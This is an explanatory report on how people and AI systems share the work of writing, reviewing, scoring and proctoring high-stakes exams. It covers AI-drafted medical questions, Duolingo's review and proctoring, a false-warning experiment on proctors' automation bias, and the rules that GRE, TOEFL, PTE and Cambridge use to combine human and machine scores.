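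Experts may misjudge difficulty partly because they are asked to estimate it as a number. Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*, describe most earlier results as disappointing and argue that experts do better when they compare questions with each other. Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, tested this kind of comparison on six GCSE mathematics papers, which pupils in England take at about 16. Experts ranked the questions by difficulty, and more than 5,000 candidates took each paper. The correlations between the experts' rankings and the candidates' results ranged from 0.26 to 0.57.

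Benton then used the marks of one randomly chosen candidate to predict how everyone else would do. On most papers, a single candidate was about as informative as the whole group of experts, and five candidates were almost certain to be more informative.

A correlation of 0.57 may sound respectable, but it improves the forecast very little. Benton measures the typical error that remains after using the experts' rankings:

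$$\text{remaining error} = SD\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-2}}$$

Here SD is the spread of real difficulty across the paper's questions, r is the correlation and n is the number of questions. On one paper with 30 questions, SD was 28.2 percentage points and r was 0.57, so the remaining error was 23.6 points. Guessing the average for every question would have given an error of about 28 points.

Experts can predict difficulty better when its source is visible. Enright and Bejar (1989), in *An Analysis of Test Writers' Expertise*, found test writers "quite good" at predicting the difficulty of analogy questions for graduate school admission, perhaps because much of that difficulty comes from vocabulary. The difficulty of medical questions is harder to predict, even for software. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, cite an analysis of 12,038 questions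 from the United States medical licensing exam, in which predictions from a model combining many features of the text had a correlation of only 0.32 with actual difficulty. In their own experiment, the language model Claude Opus 5 studied hundreds of questions with known difficulty and wrote a guide to what makes them hard. Twelve models then rated new questions with and without the guide. The guide led them to use more of the rating scale but did not consistently improve how they ranked the questions by difficulty.

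Xiong and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Razavi and Powers that reached a correlation of 0.87 on mathematics and reading questions for primary school pupils. Some of that success may come from the wide range of difficulty. Benton points out that correlations rise when a set mixes very easy and very hard questions. Questions for five-year-olds and ten-year-olds presumably differ a lot in difficulty, whereas developers of a licensing exam mostly need to tell apart questions at a similar level.

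### Questions that disadvantage a group

A question shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if it is harder for members of one group than for equally able members of another. A gap between the groups' overall results is not enough to show DIF. Suppose 80% of strong candidates and 40% of weak candidates answer a question correctly, whichever group they belong to. If three quarters of group A are strong but only half of group B, then 70% of A and 60% of B will get it right. This ten-point gap comes entirely from the difference in ability, so the question does not show DIF.

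Analysts therefore compare people with similar total scores. A common method fits this equation to the answers:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 s + b_2 g + b_3 sg$$

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, s is the candidate's total score, and g is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, there is no DIF. If only b₂ differs from zero, one group has an advantage at every level of ability. If b₃ differs from zero, the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises. The method assumes that the total score is fair, so it cannot detect a disadvantage that affects every question equally.

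Hope, Adamson and colleagues (2018), in *Using differential item functioning to evaluate potential bias*, applied this method to 2,773 questions from a British exam for doctors who want to specialise in internal medicine. They compared men with women, and white with non-white UK graduates. Only eight questions showed more than a negligible effect. The researchers showed these questions to ten clinicians involved in such exams and told them that DIF was present, but not which group was at a disadvantage. Working alone, none of the clinicians could give a convincing reason for the DIF in any of the questions.

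The clinicians may not be entirely to blame, because some of the eight questions may have been flagged by chance, and a reviewer who saw nothing wrong with those would have been right. The researchers ran 5,546 tests at the 1% level, so chance alone would have produced about 55 positive results. They got 217, which suggests that some effects were real, but none remained significant after the strictest correction for running so many tests. Hope and colleagues suggest a better experiment, in which reviewers sort a mixture of questions with and without DIF.

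Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. The review *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* reports that education studies have typically found low agreement between expert reviews and DIF statistics. Every question for the American admissions test ACT goes through a bias and sensitivity review before it is tried out, but *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* reports that some still show DIF in the trial. Duolingo, whose English test is covered below, also runs DIF statistics after its human fairness review.

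One likely reason is that many questions with DIF contain nothing improper. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 questions in American school tests, and identified the words behind the predictions. Many belonged to small topics that the tests were meant to cover. If one group of pupils has had less teaching in probability, for example, a sound probability question may show DIF. A reviewer looking for a stereotype or an unfamiliar sport will find nothing, and deleting the question would remove part of the syllabus from the test.

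This also explains why Engelhard's reviewers were so good at spotting cultural flaws. The researchers had classified those questions in advance, so the reviewers were agreeing with other readers about what looks unfair. Such review is still worth doing because a question can insult a group without being any harder for its members, and DIF statistics won't flag it. DIF statistics are also of little use for small groups, which may have too few test takers for a reliable comparison.

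### How AI-written questions compare

Most recent studies come from medical education. One of the largest, *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025), compared 100 questions written by ChatGPT-4o with 100 written by a team of 26 experts. The questions were for the exam that admits doctors to emergency medicine training in Hong Kong. Six specialists reviewed both sets, first individually and then as a group.

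| What the reviewers found in each set of 100 | ChatGPT-4o | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 6 | 4 |
| No correct answer, or more than one | 11 | 1 |
| Unclear question text | 3 | 15 |
| Wrong level for this exam | 14 | 1 |
| Grammar or spelling errors | 0 | 24 |
| Any of the listed writing flaws | 37 | 35 |

ChatGPT and the human writers had almost equal totals for writing flaws, but ChatGPT's flaws were more serious. Its questions were clean and readable, yet they often lacked a single correct answer. The human writers made more mistakes that a copy editor could fix. Smooth wording could therefore mislead a reviewer about the quality of an AI draft.

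The reviewers knew which questions came from ChatGPT, which may have influenced their judgement of the level. Nobody planted errors in the questions, so the table counts only what the six reviewers found. ChatGPT and the human writers revised their questions until the reviewers approved them. The 24 candidates who answered both sets got an average of 78% of the AI questions and 69% of the human ones right. Average discrimination was similar, at 0.22 for the AI questions and 0.26 for the human ones. But each discrimination figure compares only about six of the top candidates with about six of the bottom ones, and the candidates answered the AI questions in a mock exam three weeks before the real one.

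AI has done better in blind comparisons. Alnomasy, Alrashedi and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Write MCQs?*, asked 27 nurse educators to rate 25 questions by ChatGPT and 25 by teachers without telling them which were which. The AI questions scored slightly higher in most categories, but experts had refined them over several rounds, while each teacher had checked their own questions once. The educators also rated how well each question would separate strong from weak students, a kind of prediction that Bejar's developers could not make well, and no students took the questions to test those predictions.

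Linde and colleagues gave 82 medical students and 46 doctors 24 questions written by GPT-4o and 24 human-written ones on the same topics. The participants could not tell the two kinds apart. They answered 67% of the AI questions and 65% of the human-written ones correctly, and discrimination was 0.29 and 0.27, respectively. The researchers had selected and corrected the AI questions before the test. For two of the 24 topics, both of the model's first drafts were unsuitable and the researchers had to prompt it again, and they also corrected or removed a few factual errors. With so few questions, the result is compatible with the AI questions' discrimination being anywhere from about 0.05 lower to 0.08 higher than that of the human-written ones.

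Two smaller comparisons also found no clear difference in discrimination. The averages for AI and human questions were 0.24 and 0.28 in *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions*, and 0.08 and 0.09 in *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*. But when 159 medical students took a paediatrics test for *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, the AI questions averaged 0.19, against 0.29 for the human ones. More than half of the AI questions fell below the usual minimum of 0.20, compared with about a quarter of the human ones, and three had negative discrimination. Expert approval ratings would not have distinguished this test from the more successful ones.

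The anaesthesiology study also shows how the two kinds of check can work together. The researchers dropped one expert-written question because its discrimination was −0.22, although 86% of students had answered it correctly. The wording of its key turned out to be unclear, a fault that was visible in the text but that nobody noticed until they had the students' answers.

Nearly all these drafts came from models that are now old. Law and colleagues cite error rates of 30% to 40% in studies of the earlier ChatGPT-3.5, compared with 6% in their own study. Current models probably make even fewer mistakes, which helps reviewers but also makes the remaining errors harder to find by sampling.

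### Ten times as many drafts

In Hong Kong, AI cut the writing time from 71 hours to 2, but the review time only fell from 17 hours to 15. Review took up less than a fifth of the work on the human-written questions and about three fifths of the work on the AI-written ones. In *Is AI the answer?*, Steighner (2026) recalls worrying in an earlier testing job that large numbers of generated questions would create a backlog for the experts. Steighner now works for the testing software company Surpass, which says that drafts made with its AI need fewer edits than others, though somebody still has to read them.

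Suppose the six Hong Kong reviewers still have 15 hours between them, but AI now supplies 1,000 drafts instead of 100.

| How they use the 15 hours | Time per question | Questions nobody reads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 drafts, all six read everything | 90 seconds per reviewer | 0 |
| 1,000 drafts, all six read everything | 9 seconds per reviewer | 0 |
| 1,000 drafts, one reviewer for each | 54 seconds | 0 |
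| 1,000 drafts, all six read a sample of 100 | 90 seconds per reviewer | 900 |

Nobody can check a medical fact in nine seconds. A single reader with 54 seconds might, but the programme would then lose the second opinion. Tired reviewers may also become lenient, so *We Can Do Better* (2024), a guide to writing attitude surveys, recommends giving each expert only 15 to 20 questions. At 20 each, reading 1,000 drafts once would take 50 experts.

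Reviewing only a sample lets reviewers read carefully, but they miss most of the faulty questions. Suppose they read a random 100 of 1,000 drafts. If 11% of the drafts lack a single correct answer, as in Hong Kong, the batch contains 110 such questions, of which about 11 will be in the sample and 99 will go unread. The reviewers would at least notice that the batch was bad and could send it back. If the rate is only 1%, the batch contains ten faulty questions, and there is a 35% chance that the sample includes none of them. Even perfect reviewers would then report a clean batch. A clean sample of this size is compatible with nearly 30 faulty questions among the 1,000.

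The extra drafts do no harm if an editor picks the best 100 before the panel meets, because the panel's workload stays the same. They become dangerous when a programme wants all 1,000 in its question bank. Pretesting can then find many of the questions that perform badly, but only if enough test takers answer each one.

### Duplicates and narrow content

Some faults appear only when questions are reviewed as a set. The Hong Kong reviewers counted a question as a duplicate if another one asked about the same disease, and found 14 duplicates among the AI questions and 7 among the human ones. Each question in such a pair may be sound, but if both appear in the same exam, one may reveal the answer to the other, and a candidate who knows that disease well has an advantage on both.

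Duplicates become harder to catch as the number of drafts grows, because a reviewer has to see both questions in a pair to notice the repetition. A set of 100 questions contains 4,950 possible pairs, and a set of 1,000 contains 499,500. If ten reviewers divide the 1,000 questions equally, no reviewer sees both questions in about 90% of the pairs. Reading only a sample is worse, because a tenth of the questions contains only about a hundredth of the pairs.

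Content can also narrow without repetition. The reviewers in Hong Kong sorted the questions by the kind of thinking they required. Of the AI questions, 84 tested only memory or understanding, compared with 56 of the human ones. Only three required candidates to analyse a problem, compared with 18 of the human ones. The prompts did not specify harder kinds of thinking, so better instructions might have helped. A panel that judged each question separately could have approved them all and still produced an exam that tested mostly recall.

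Software can compare the number of questions on each topic and skill with the exam's plan before the panel starts work. It can also search the whole question bank for *enemy items*, which are questions that should not appear in the same exam. Steighner lists this search among the more useful jobs for AI. A subject expert still has to decide whether two questions about heart failure, for example, test the same thing.

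## The Duolingo English Test

The Duolingo English Test is an online exam that people take at home, mostly to show universities that their English is good enough for study. It lasts about an hour, gives scores from 10 to 160, and counts towards admission to more than 5,900 academic programmes. The company's technical manual, *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025), reports 467,174 certified tests in the year to June 2025.

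Duolingo calls its use of AI "human-in-the-loop", a phrase the manual applies to all human involvement in building and managing AI systems. That definition is broad enough to fit almost any test. A 2024 talk, *Building a High Stakes Online Test with Human-in-the-loop AI*, divided the process into five stages: writing the questions, grading the answers, estimating how hard each question is, choosing questions for each test taker, and looking for cheating. Software does the scoring, and people examine individual cases only in the first and last stages. They read each draft question before Duolingo uses it, and they watch each recorded session before the result goes out.

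### How people review the questions

Engineers write prompts for each question type and refine them until few of the resulting draft questions are unusable or need repair by hand. A finished prompt can yield thousands of questions quickly. People design the question types, and applied linguists chose the photographs that test takers describe.

Software first removes drafts with obvious language errors, possibly discriminatory wording, or terms unacceptable in any context. Subject experts then read every remaining draft, edit it if necessary and check its facts, since a false statement could distract a test taker who knows it is false. Two or three reviewers then judge each question for fairness and bias. They look for specialised or culture-specific knowledge and for distracting content such as stereotypes and violence. If they flag a question, Duolingo edits it or leaves it out.

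Using an AI-drafted question is therefore an AI-assisted decision. Naismith and colleagues write that the process "guarantees" that every question meets strict quality standards, but their account does not give the share of drafts that reviewers edit or reject. Duolingo could presumably calculate this, because its review software tracks the edits to each question, the time reviewers take and how much they agree. Without the figures, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers fix a third of the drafts or approve nearly all of them unchanged. Duolingo also mixes training questions into the reviewers' normal work to check their consistency and give them feedback. This is close to seeding errors, but reviewers can be consistent and still miss the same faults.

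If statistics on differential item functioning (DIF) later flag a question, experts review it again and may keep it if they consider it fair and relevant to English ability. This check is slower because the question bank is large, with tens of thousands of questions according to Duolingo. If it held 40,000 and each test used 40, a question would get only about 470 answers a year on average, and far fewer from any one nationality. But few people would see a bad question before Duolingo found it.

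### Scores without human scorers

AI scores every answer on the test, according to Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026). Most reading and listening questions have right answers fixed in advance, so scoring them is much like marking a multiple-choice test by machine. But test takers also write for up to five minutes and speak for up to three minutes on a single prompt. One scoring engine grades their writing for content, coherence, grammar and vocabulary, and another grades their speech for the same qualities plus fluency and pronunciation. The engines rely on indirect measures, such as words per second for fluency.

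As with other scoring engines, people contribute before the test, through the rubrics and sample scores that Burstein and LaFlair describe in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024). The score of record is an AI-final decision. The writing score, for example, is a weighted average of the engine's grades and includes no human grade. Some other programmes send unusual answers to people, but Duolingo's system gives very low scores to answers that are off-topic, repetitive or nearly meaningless.

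To evaluate the engines, Duolingo had experienced English teachers and assessors score answers from 2,460 writing sessions and 1,922 speaking sessions. The correlation between engine and human scores was 0.85 for writing and 0.84 for speaking, compared with 0.87 and 0.85 between two humans. These are good results, but the comparison slightly favours the engines because their figures use human ratings averaged over each session, while the human figures use single answers. Averaging removes some of the random error in human ratings, which tends to raise the correlation.

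Duolingo tells teachers that the AI "agreed with humans about 85% of the time". This figure appears to be the same correlation written as a percentage, which would be a mistake. If an engine scored every answer exactly one point lower than a human did, the correlation would be 1, but the two would never agree.

People do monitor the scoring as a whole. Every week, assessment experts review statistics on scores, test takers, repeat test takers, question performance and how often each question appears. They investigate anything unusual and decide whether it is a false alarm. These reviews could reveal that the scoring engine had suddenly become too harsh, but they are unlikely to reveal a few badly scored essays. Duolingo certifies about 9,000 tests a week. If the engine gave 1% of those test takers a writing score 20 points too low, the weekly average writing score would fall by only 0.2 points,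 less than its normal random variation of about 0.25. Each of the 90 people affected would lose about five points from their overall score, which could put them below a university's minimum.

Duolingo writes that automated models generate the test's scores, which are then "reviewed as part of" certification. People review every session at that point, but they are deciding whether the result is valid, not whether an essay deserved a higher grade. Applicants can easily misunderstand this when the study portal Mastersportal's *How the Duolingo English Test Is Scored in 2026* tells them that the test uses "both AI scoring technology and human review" for speaking and writing. Universities also receive one writing sample and one speaking sample from each applicant, so an admissions officer can form a separate opinion of the applicant's English, but this doesn't change the reported score.

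### What a test taker can appeal

A test taker cannot appeal a certified score, according to the student recruitment agency AECC. Someone who thinks the engine misjudged an essay can take the test again but cannot ask a person to read the essay. (Pearson, by contrast, accepts requests for a rescore of its English test, as described in Pearson's *Requesting a PTE Rescore or Technical Review*.)

Appeals are for people whose results Duolingo has refused to certify. They have 72 hours to appeal and can do so once for each result. A specialist reviews the session and replies within four business days. Even this depends on the reason for the refusal, which Duolingo sorts into three categories:

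| Finding | Meaning | Consequence | Appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violation | The test environment may not have been secure | Retake if attempts remain | No |
| Possible misconduct | Strong evidence of possible outside help | The paid attempt expires | Yes |
| Evident misconduct | The person received outside help | Permanent ban | Yes |

Duolingo may suspend an account for a year over a pattern of rule violations or possible misconduct on several tests within 365 days. Saving appeals for the more serious findings seems reasonable, but it means a person could lose access to the test for months because of findings they never had a chance to appeal.

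### Proctors and AI warnings

Proctors, the people who check for cheating, have much more power than anyone involved in scoring. After the test, they watch recordings of the test taker and the screen, which they can pause or slow down. Software flags possible problems, including copied text, answers that a chatbot may have written, unusual typing, glances away from the screen and the sounds of other devices. A proctor then makes an AI-assisted decision about whether to certify the test. The software's warnings do not invalidate a test by themselves.

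The security rules change often. *Changes to the Duolingo English Test*, by the test-preparation company Arno, lists a room scan, an ear scan and a compulsory mobile app among the recent additions. In May 2026, Duolingo confirmed that a human proctor still reviews every session. It also wrote that proctors use the software's "diagnosis" in their review. That word suggests a conclusion, but proctors are supposed to treat the software's output as a preliminary alert.

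Duolingo's accounts of how many proctors review each test conflict. According to the July 2025 manual, at least two proctors independently review every session, and a senior proctor or manager joins them if necessary. But the independent blog TOEFL Resources reports, in an undated post, that Duolingo staff said in an online question session that about 90% of tests are reviewed by only one proctor. The procedure may have changed between the two accounts. The difference matters because a second, independent proctor could catch the first one's mistakes.

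### The experiment with false warnings

Duolingo has tested whether its proctors judge the warnings for themselves. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) studied warnings about *copy-typing*, which is typing out a text from another source instead of composing it. The software looks for this by measuring how long each key is held down and the time between presses. At the setting used in the experiment, it would flag about 1% of people who were not copy-typing.

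The researchers randomly selected 170 old sessions in which the software had raised no copy-typing warning and proctors had found no misconduct. They left out any that had gone to a second review as borderline or complex. The software's average rating for the selected sessions corresponds to a copy-typing probability of about 0.2%, so these were not close calls. The researchers then added false copy-typing warnings to the sessions and mixed them into the proctors' normal work without telling the proctors. The test takers already had their certified scores, so the experiment could not harm them.

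The first round ran from January 30 to February 13, 2025. Proctors rejected only 50% of the false warnings.

On March 28, Duolingo changed the proctors' guidelines. The old version told them to look for irregular typing, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. The software had already reported irregular typing, so a proctor could easily take the warning itself as evidence that it was correct. The new version dropped irregular typing, added the presence of an external resource, and told proctors not to uphold a warning unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second round, from July 15 to 31, the researchers used another 170 sessions, and proctors rejected 71% of the false warnings.

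To compare the rounds, the researchers fitted this equation:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + u_j$$

Here p is the chance that proctor j rejects a false warning, and x is 0 under the old guidelines and 1 under the new ones. The term $u_j$ accounts for some proctors rejecting more warnings than others. The estimate for $\beta_1$ was 0.88, so the odds of rejection rose by a factor of $e^{0.88}$, or 2.4, from 1:1 (a 50% chance) to 2.4:1 (71%). A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.001).

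The researchers also compared the three largest nationality groups and looked at how proctors handled genuine warnings, meaning those that the software had raised in normal operation:

| Share of warnings that proctors rejected | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| All false warnings | 50% | 71% |
| False warnings, Western test takers | 68% | 87% |
| False warnings, Chinese test takers | 18% | 71% |
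| False warnings, Indian test takers | 40% | 58% |
| Genuine warnings | 9% | 13% |

("Western" here means American, Canadian and French.)

Under the old guidelines, proctors upheld about four in five false warnings against Chinese test takers, compared with about one in three against Western ones. The gap was statistically significant, even though the groups had only 28 and 25 people. It was no longer significant under the new guidelines, but that round had just 17 Chinese test takers, so a real gap of 16 points could easily have been missed. The gap between Indian and Western test takers was significant under the new guidelines but not the old ones. Belzak and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a mismatch between proctors and test takers may be partly responsible, since 70% of proctors are in the Americas or Europe and only 13% are in Asia.

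### How independent were the proctors?

The proctors clearly used what they saw in the videos to judge the warnings, rather than simply approving them all. Even under the old guidelines, they rejected 50% of the false warnings and 9% of the genuine ones. Under the new guidelines, the gap between the two rates grew from 41 to 58 points, which suggests that the guidelines helped the proctors tell false warnings from genuine ones and did not just make them more lenient.

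But the proctors' judgement was not independent of the software either. Other proctors had found no misconduct in these same sessions, and the false warning was the main thing that had changed, so an independent reviewer should have rejected nearly all of the warnings. Proctors formally had the final say, yet they upheld half of the false warnings at first and still upheld 29% after Duolingo explicitly told them to look for other evidence. The old guidelines probably caused some of the initial problem, but the remaining 29% looks more like automation bias.

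The experiment would be more convincing with a control group. The researchers could have asked proctors to review some of the same sessions again without a warning. Proctors sometimes disagree, and a second one might have found copy-typing in a few sessions that the first had cleared. This is very unlikely to have happened in half of them, but the study cannot show exactly how many mistakes the warnings caused.

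The improvement is also less certain than the effect of the warnings. Belzak and colleagues point out that the two rounds used different sessions, several months apart, so something other than the guidelines may have contributed. They also cannot say whether the extra rejections of genuine warnings were good or bad, because nobody knows which of those test takers had cheated.

By a rough calculation, the software would wrongly flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 honest test takers. If proctors treated these warnings like the ones in the experiment, they would uphold 500 under the old guidelines and 290 under the new ones. The real numbers could be higher, because people flagged by mistake may type or behave unusually, whereas the software had found nothing suspicious in the sessions used in the experiment. A second proctor or an appeal might save some of these test takers' results, but the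 experiment did not measure this.

Duolingo's regular quality checks had apparently not revealed the problem. ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026), a software company's summary of a Duolingo talk, reports that the same proctors consistently scored above 90% on accuracy checks. The manual describes one such check, in which proctors review the same sessions and learn what the majority decided. If most of them trust the software too much, a proctor who does the same will get a high score. False warnings have a known answer, so Duolingo would learn more by using them regularly than by measuring agreement alone.

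Duolingo also uses the proctors' answers to improve its models. According to ZenML, proctors used to answer a single yes-or-no question about whether the software had detected headphones. If the test taker was wearing a hearing aid, proctors would answer no to avoid a false accusation, even though the software had correctly spotted something that looked like headphones. Those answers trained the model incorrectly. Duolingo now asks separately whether the software identified the object correctly and whether the person broke a rule.

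### The company's AI standards

Duolingo first published its own rules for using AI on the test in 2023. The current version, *The Duolingo English Test Responsible AI Standards* (Burstein, 2025), covers validity and reliability, fairness, privacy and security, and accountability and transparency. It describes human oversight as "essential" in high-stakes testing, but the oversight it calls for differs at each stage.

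The standards call for human review of AI-generated content in questions. They also call for checks of the scoring engines' accuracy and fairness, including agreement with human raters, but do not require a person to read any particular test taker's answer. For security, they require human involvement in proctoring, training for proctors in using AI, and a way for proctors to report bias in it. They require an appeals process only for suspected cheating, so the lack of appeals against scores is consistent with the standards.

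Many of the oversight provisions call for Duolingo to document things such as the reviewers' qualifications and demographics or the help they get in working with AI. One calls for it to acknowledge potential automation bias, the habit of "favoring system outputs". None limits how many false warnings proctors may uphold or requires Duolingo to keep measuring how often they do so. Duolingo could have met the documentation requirement even when its proctors were upholding half of the false warnings.

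The standards are also voluntary. According to a legal disclaimer, they are not binding, Duolingo may revise them at any time, and its practices may differ from them. Burstein mentions an internal database that records how the company applies the standards. That database would be more useful to an outside auditor than the standards.

### Evidence from inside and outside the company

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Duolingo, whose employees wrote the manual, the standards, the paper by Burstein and LaFlair, and the proctor study. The manual mentions an external evaluation of the test against the American professional standards, but the published figures on scoring accuracy come from Duolingo. The proctor study deserves more trust than most company research because its main finding is embarrassing for Duolingo.

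Outside experts have criticised the test, especially in its early years. Duolingo's *Why we hired one of our most vocal critics* describes a review whose two authors did not think there was enough research to recommend the test for university admissions. One of them joined Duolingo in 2020. The test has since gained new speaking, writing and reading tasks, so the review doesn't describe the current version well. More generally, *Using Technology to Restore Trust in Testing*, published by the British higher education think tank HEPI, accuses some providers of English tests of being too ready to compromise on standards and argues that human oversight becomes more important as the stakes rise.

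Outsiders could check the scoring engines fairly easily if Duolingo gave them a random sample of answers and scores, because independent examiners could score the same answers without seeing the engines' scores. The proctor experiment would be harder to repeat because it requires slipping false warnings into the proctors' real work, which an outside researcher could do only with Duolingo's cooperation.

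## Admissions and English tests scored by people and machines

Duolingo's engines score essays without a human score for comparison. Other admissions and English tests have people and machines score some of the same answers, so they need a rule for combining the two scores. The rule determines whether a machine's mistake leads to a second reading or lowers the candidate's score.

The best-documented engine is e-rater, from Educational Testing Service (ETS). ETS makes the GRE, a test for admission to graduate and business schools, and the TOEFL, an English test. E-rater measures features of an essay such as grammar errors, word length and organisation, and adds them up using fixed weights. The model ETS chose for the GRE leaves out vocabulary specific to the topic, so it can score answers to any essay question but barely measures their content.

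### The engine as a check

ETS has used e-rater to check human scores on GRE essays since 2008, according to *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014). Before that, two people read every essay. Under the 2008 rule, one person and e-rater score each essay separately. If the scores are no more than half a point apart, ETS uses the human score. If the gap is larger, ETS discards e-rater's score, a second person reads the essay, and ETS averages the two human scores. If those two scores differ by more than a point, a third person reads the essay.

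In other chapters of the same volume, the rule is that a second person reads the essay whenever the human score differs from the rounded e-rater score. This is the same rule in practice, because human scores are whole numbers and an engine score rounds to 4 when it lies within half a point of 4. ETS's forecasts also fit this rule. It expected 41% of "issue" essays (which argue for an opinion) and 47% of "argument" essays (which criticise someone else's reasoning) to need a second human, and the remaining 59% and 53% match the rates of exact agreement in its trial.

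The check still saves a lot of work. ETS counted more than 655,000 GRE test takers in 2012, each writing two essays. At the forecast rates, the check would have eliminated more than 700,000 of about 2.6 million human readings.

Although every reported score comes from people, e-rater affects results indirectly because it determines which essays get a second human reading. If the first reader scores an essay a point too low and e-rater's score matches, no second person reads it.

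### The engine as a contributor

Under a contributory rule, the programme usually averages the human and machine scores unless they are far apart. Large gaps are rare. In the trial, e-rater came within a point of the human score on 98% of issue essays and 96% of argument essays. If ETS accepted one-point gaps, it would need hardly any second readings.

*Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman, 2017) argued for switching the GRE to this rule, but it is hard to establish whether ETS did. PrepScholar, a test-preparation company, says a candidate's score is the average of the human and e-rater scores if the two "closely agree", and the average of two human scores if they don't. But its explanation still refers to two essays, and the GRE has had only one since September 22, 2023. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025),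 written for universities, mentions that essays receive an e-rater score but gives no formula or threshold, so a university that relies on it cannot tell whether the machine's score counts toward an applicant's result.

ETS gave scoring engines a larger role in the TOEFL earlier. Two people scored each Speaking answer until August 1, 2019, when an engine called SpeechRater replaced one of them, according to a report from an ETS seminar on the blog TOEFL Resources. ETS also used e-rater alongside human ratings for the test's older writing tasks.

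ETS redesigned the TOEFL on January 21, 2026. According to its *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025), ETS's own AI engine now scores the Speaking and Writing answers. ETS calls human rating "a critical component" because human ratings train the engine and "provide oversight". Almost any scoring engine is trained on human ratings. The oversight consists of people reviewing a sample while AI "manages most of the scoring", according to an ETS document quoted by TOEFL Resources. ETS does not tell teachers how large the sample is, what gap between the scores would matter, or whether a reviewer's score replaces the engine's. For most candidates, the AI's score therefore appears to be final.

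Sabancı University's *2026 TOEFL iBT*, a page for its students, states that both human raters and an AI engine evaluate the responses. The test as a whole uses both, but apparently not for each answer, and applicants could easily miss this distinction.

### PTE Academic and Cambridge's hybrid marking

Pearson has moved in the opposite direction. Its English test, PTE Academic, is still "primarily AI scored", according to a Pearson press release, but human experts now help to detect copied or unoriginal answers. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, people and AI both score the content of answers to seven of the 22 question types, including the essay, the summaries and the description of an image. If the two scores differ, a second human expert decides the score. The experts see only the answer, not the candidate's name, photograph or nationality, and different experts usually mark different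 answers from the same test.

The machine alone still scores pronunciation and fluency, so a single spoken answer can receive an AI-assisted score for content and a fully automated score for pronunciation. Pearson describes human review as "a small part of the process", but it gives people the final say on the content score. It does not explain whether the second expert sees the earlier scores. Seeing them would make that expert's judgement less independent.

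Cambridge uses a third approach for the writing papers of several digital exams, including B1 Preliminary and B2 First. According to Cambridge English's *A guide to hybrid marking of Writing*, an engine trained on tens of thousands of marked answers scores each response and gives the score a confidence level. Examiners mark low-confidence answers, answers that look unusual, and a random sample. The rest keep the machine's score. Cambridge English's *Building a validity argument for the Speaking test* (2020) reports that examiners were already marking low-confidence answers in Cambridge's Linguaskill speaking test.

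Cambridge English's *Can AI measure our English-speaking skills?* (2023) quotes one of its researchers as saying that hybrid marking "keeps a human in the loop at all times". However, examiners do not mark an answer that the engine scored with confidence, though they do mark other candidates' answers.

### One essay under each rule

Suppose a human reader gives an essay 3 out of 6 and the engine gives it 4. A second reader, if the rule calls for one, might agree with either of them. The real tests use different scales and combine several answers, but the same two scores show how the rules work:

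| Rule | Result if the second reader gives 3 | Result if the second reader gives 4 | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check (GRE from 2008) | 3 | 3.5 | Triggers a second reading |
| Contributor with a one-point limit | 3.5 | 3.5 | Supplies half the score |
| Second human decides (PTE content) | 3 | 4 | Triggers a second reading |
| Hybrid, engine confident (Cambridge) | 4 | 4 | Supplies the whole score |
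| Hybrid, engine unsure (Cambridge) | 3 | 3 | Sends the essay to an examiner |
| Engine scores (TOEFL from 2026) | 4 | 4 | Supplies the whole score |

The last row applies only if no reviewer changes the score, and the row for high-confidence scores from the Cambridge engine applies only if the answer is neither unusual nor in the random sample.

Under the contributory rule, the engine can move the result by at most half the permitted gap, or half a point when the limit is one point. If the engine had given this essay a 5, the gap would have exceeded the limit. In the version that PrepScholar describes, the engine's score would then not have counted, so a moderately wrong engine score distorts the result more than a very wrong one.

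Half a point is only slightly more than the standard error of a GRE writing score, which ETS puts at 0.40 points. The standard error is the typical distance between a candidate's score and their long-run average. ETS's choice of rule still matters to a candidate who needs a 3.5.

### Which rule gives the most accurate scores

One study that Wendler and Bridgeman include compared the rules directly. It used 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice. The benchmark was each person's score from one sitting, based on at least four human ratings. The researcher, Brent Bridgeman, then worked out what each rule would have produced at the other sitting:

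| Scoring of each essay | Within half a point of the benchmark | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One human | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One human, checked by e-rater | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Average of one human and e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

The contributory rule performed slightly better than two human readers and needed about half as many readings. This is the best argument for counting the machine's score. The rule did better partly because people are inconsistent. On issue essays, another study found a correlation of 0.74 between two human readers and about 0.79 between a human reader and e-rater.

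An older study is less favourable. About 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote GRE essays and submitted coursework, which trained readers graded. Scores from two humans correlated at 0.38 with the coursework grades, compared with 0.33 for one human plus e-rater, 0.31 for one human and 0.24 for e-rater alone. Adding a second human to the first therefore improved the correlation more than adding e-rater did. That version of e-rater is more than 25 years old, so the exact figures matter less than the choice of benchmark. Coursework is closer to what graduate schools want to predict than another score on the same test.

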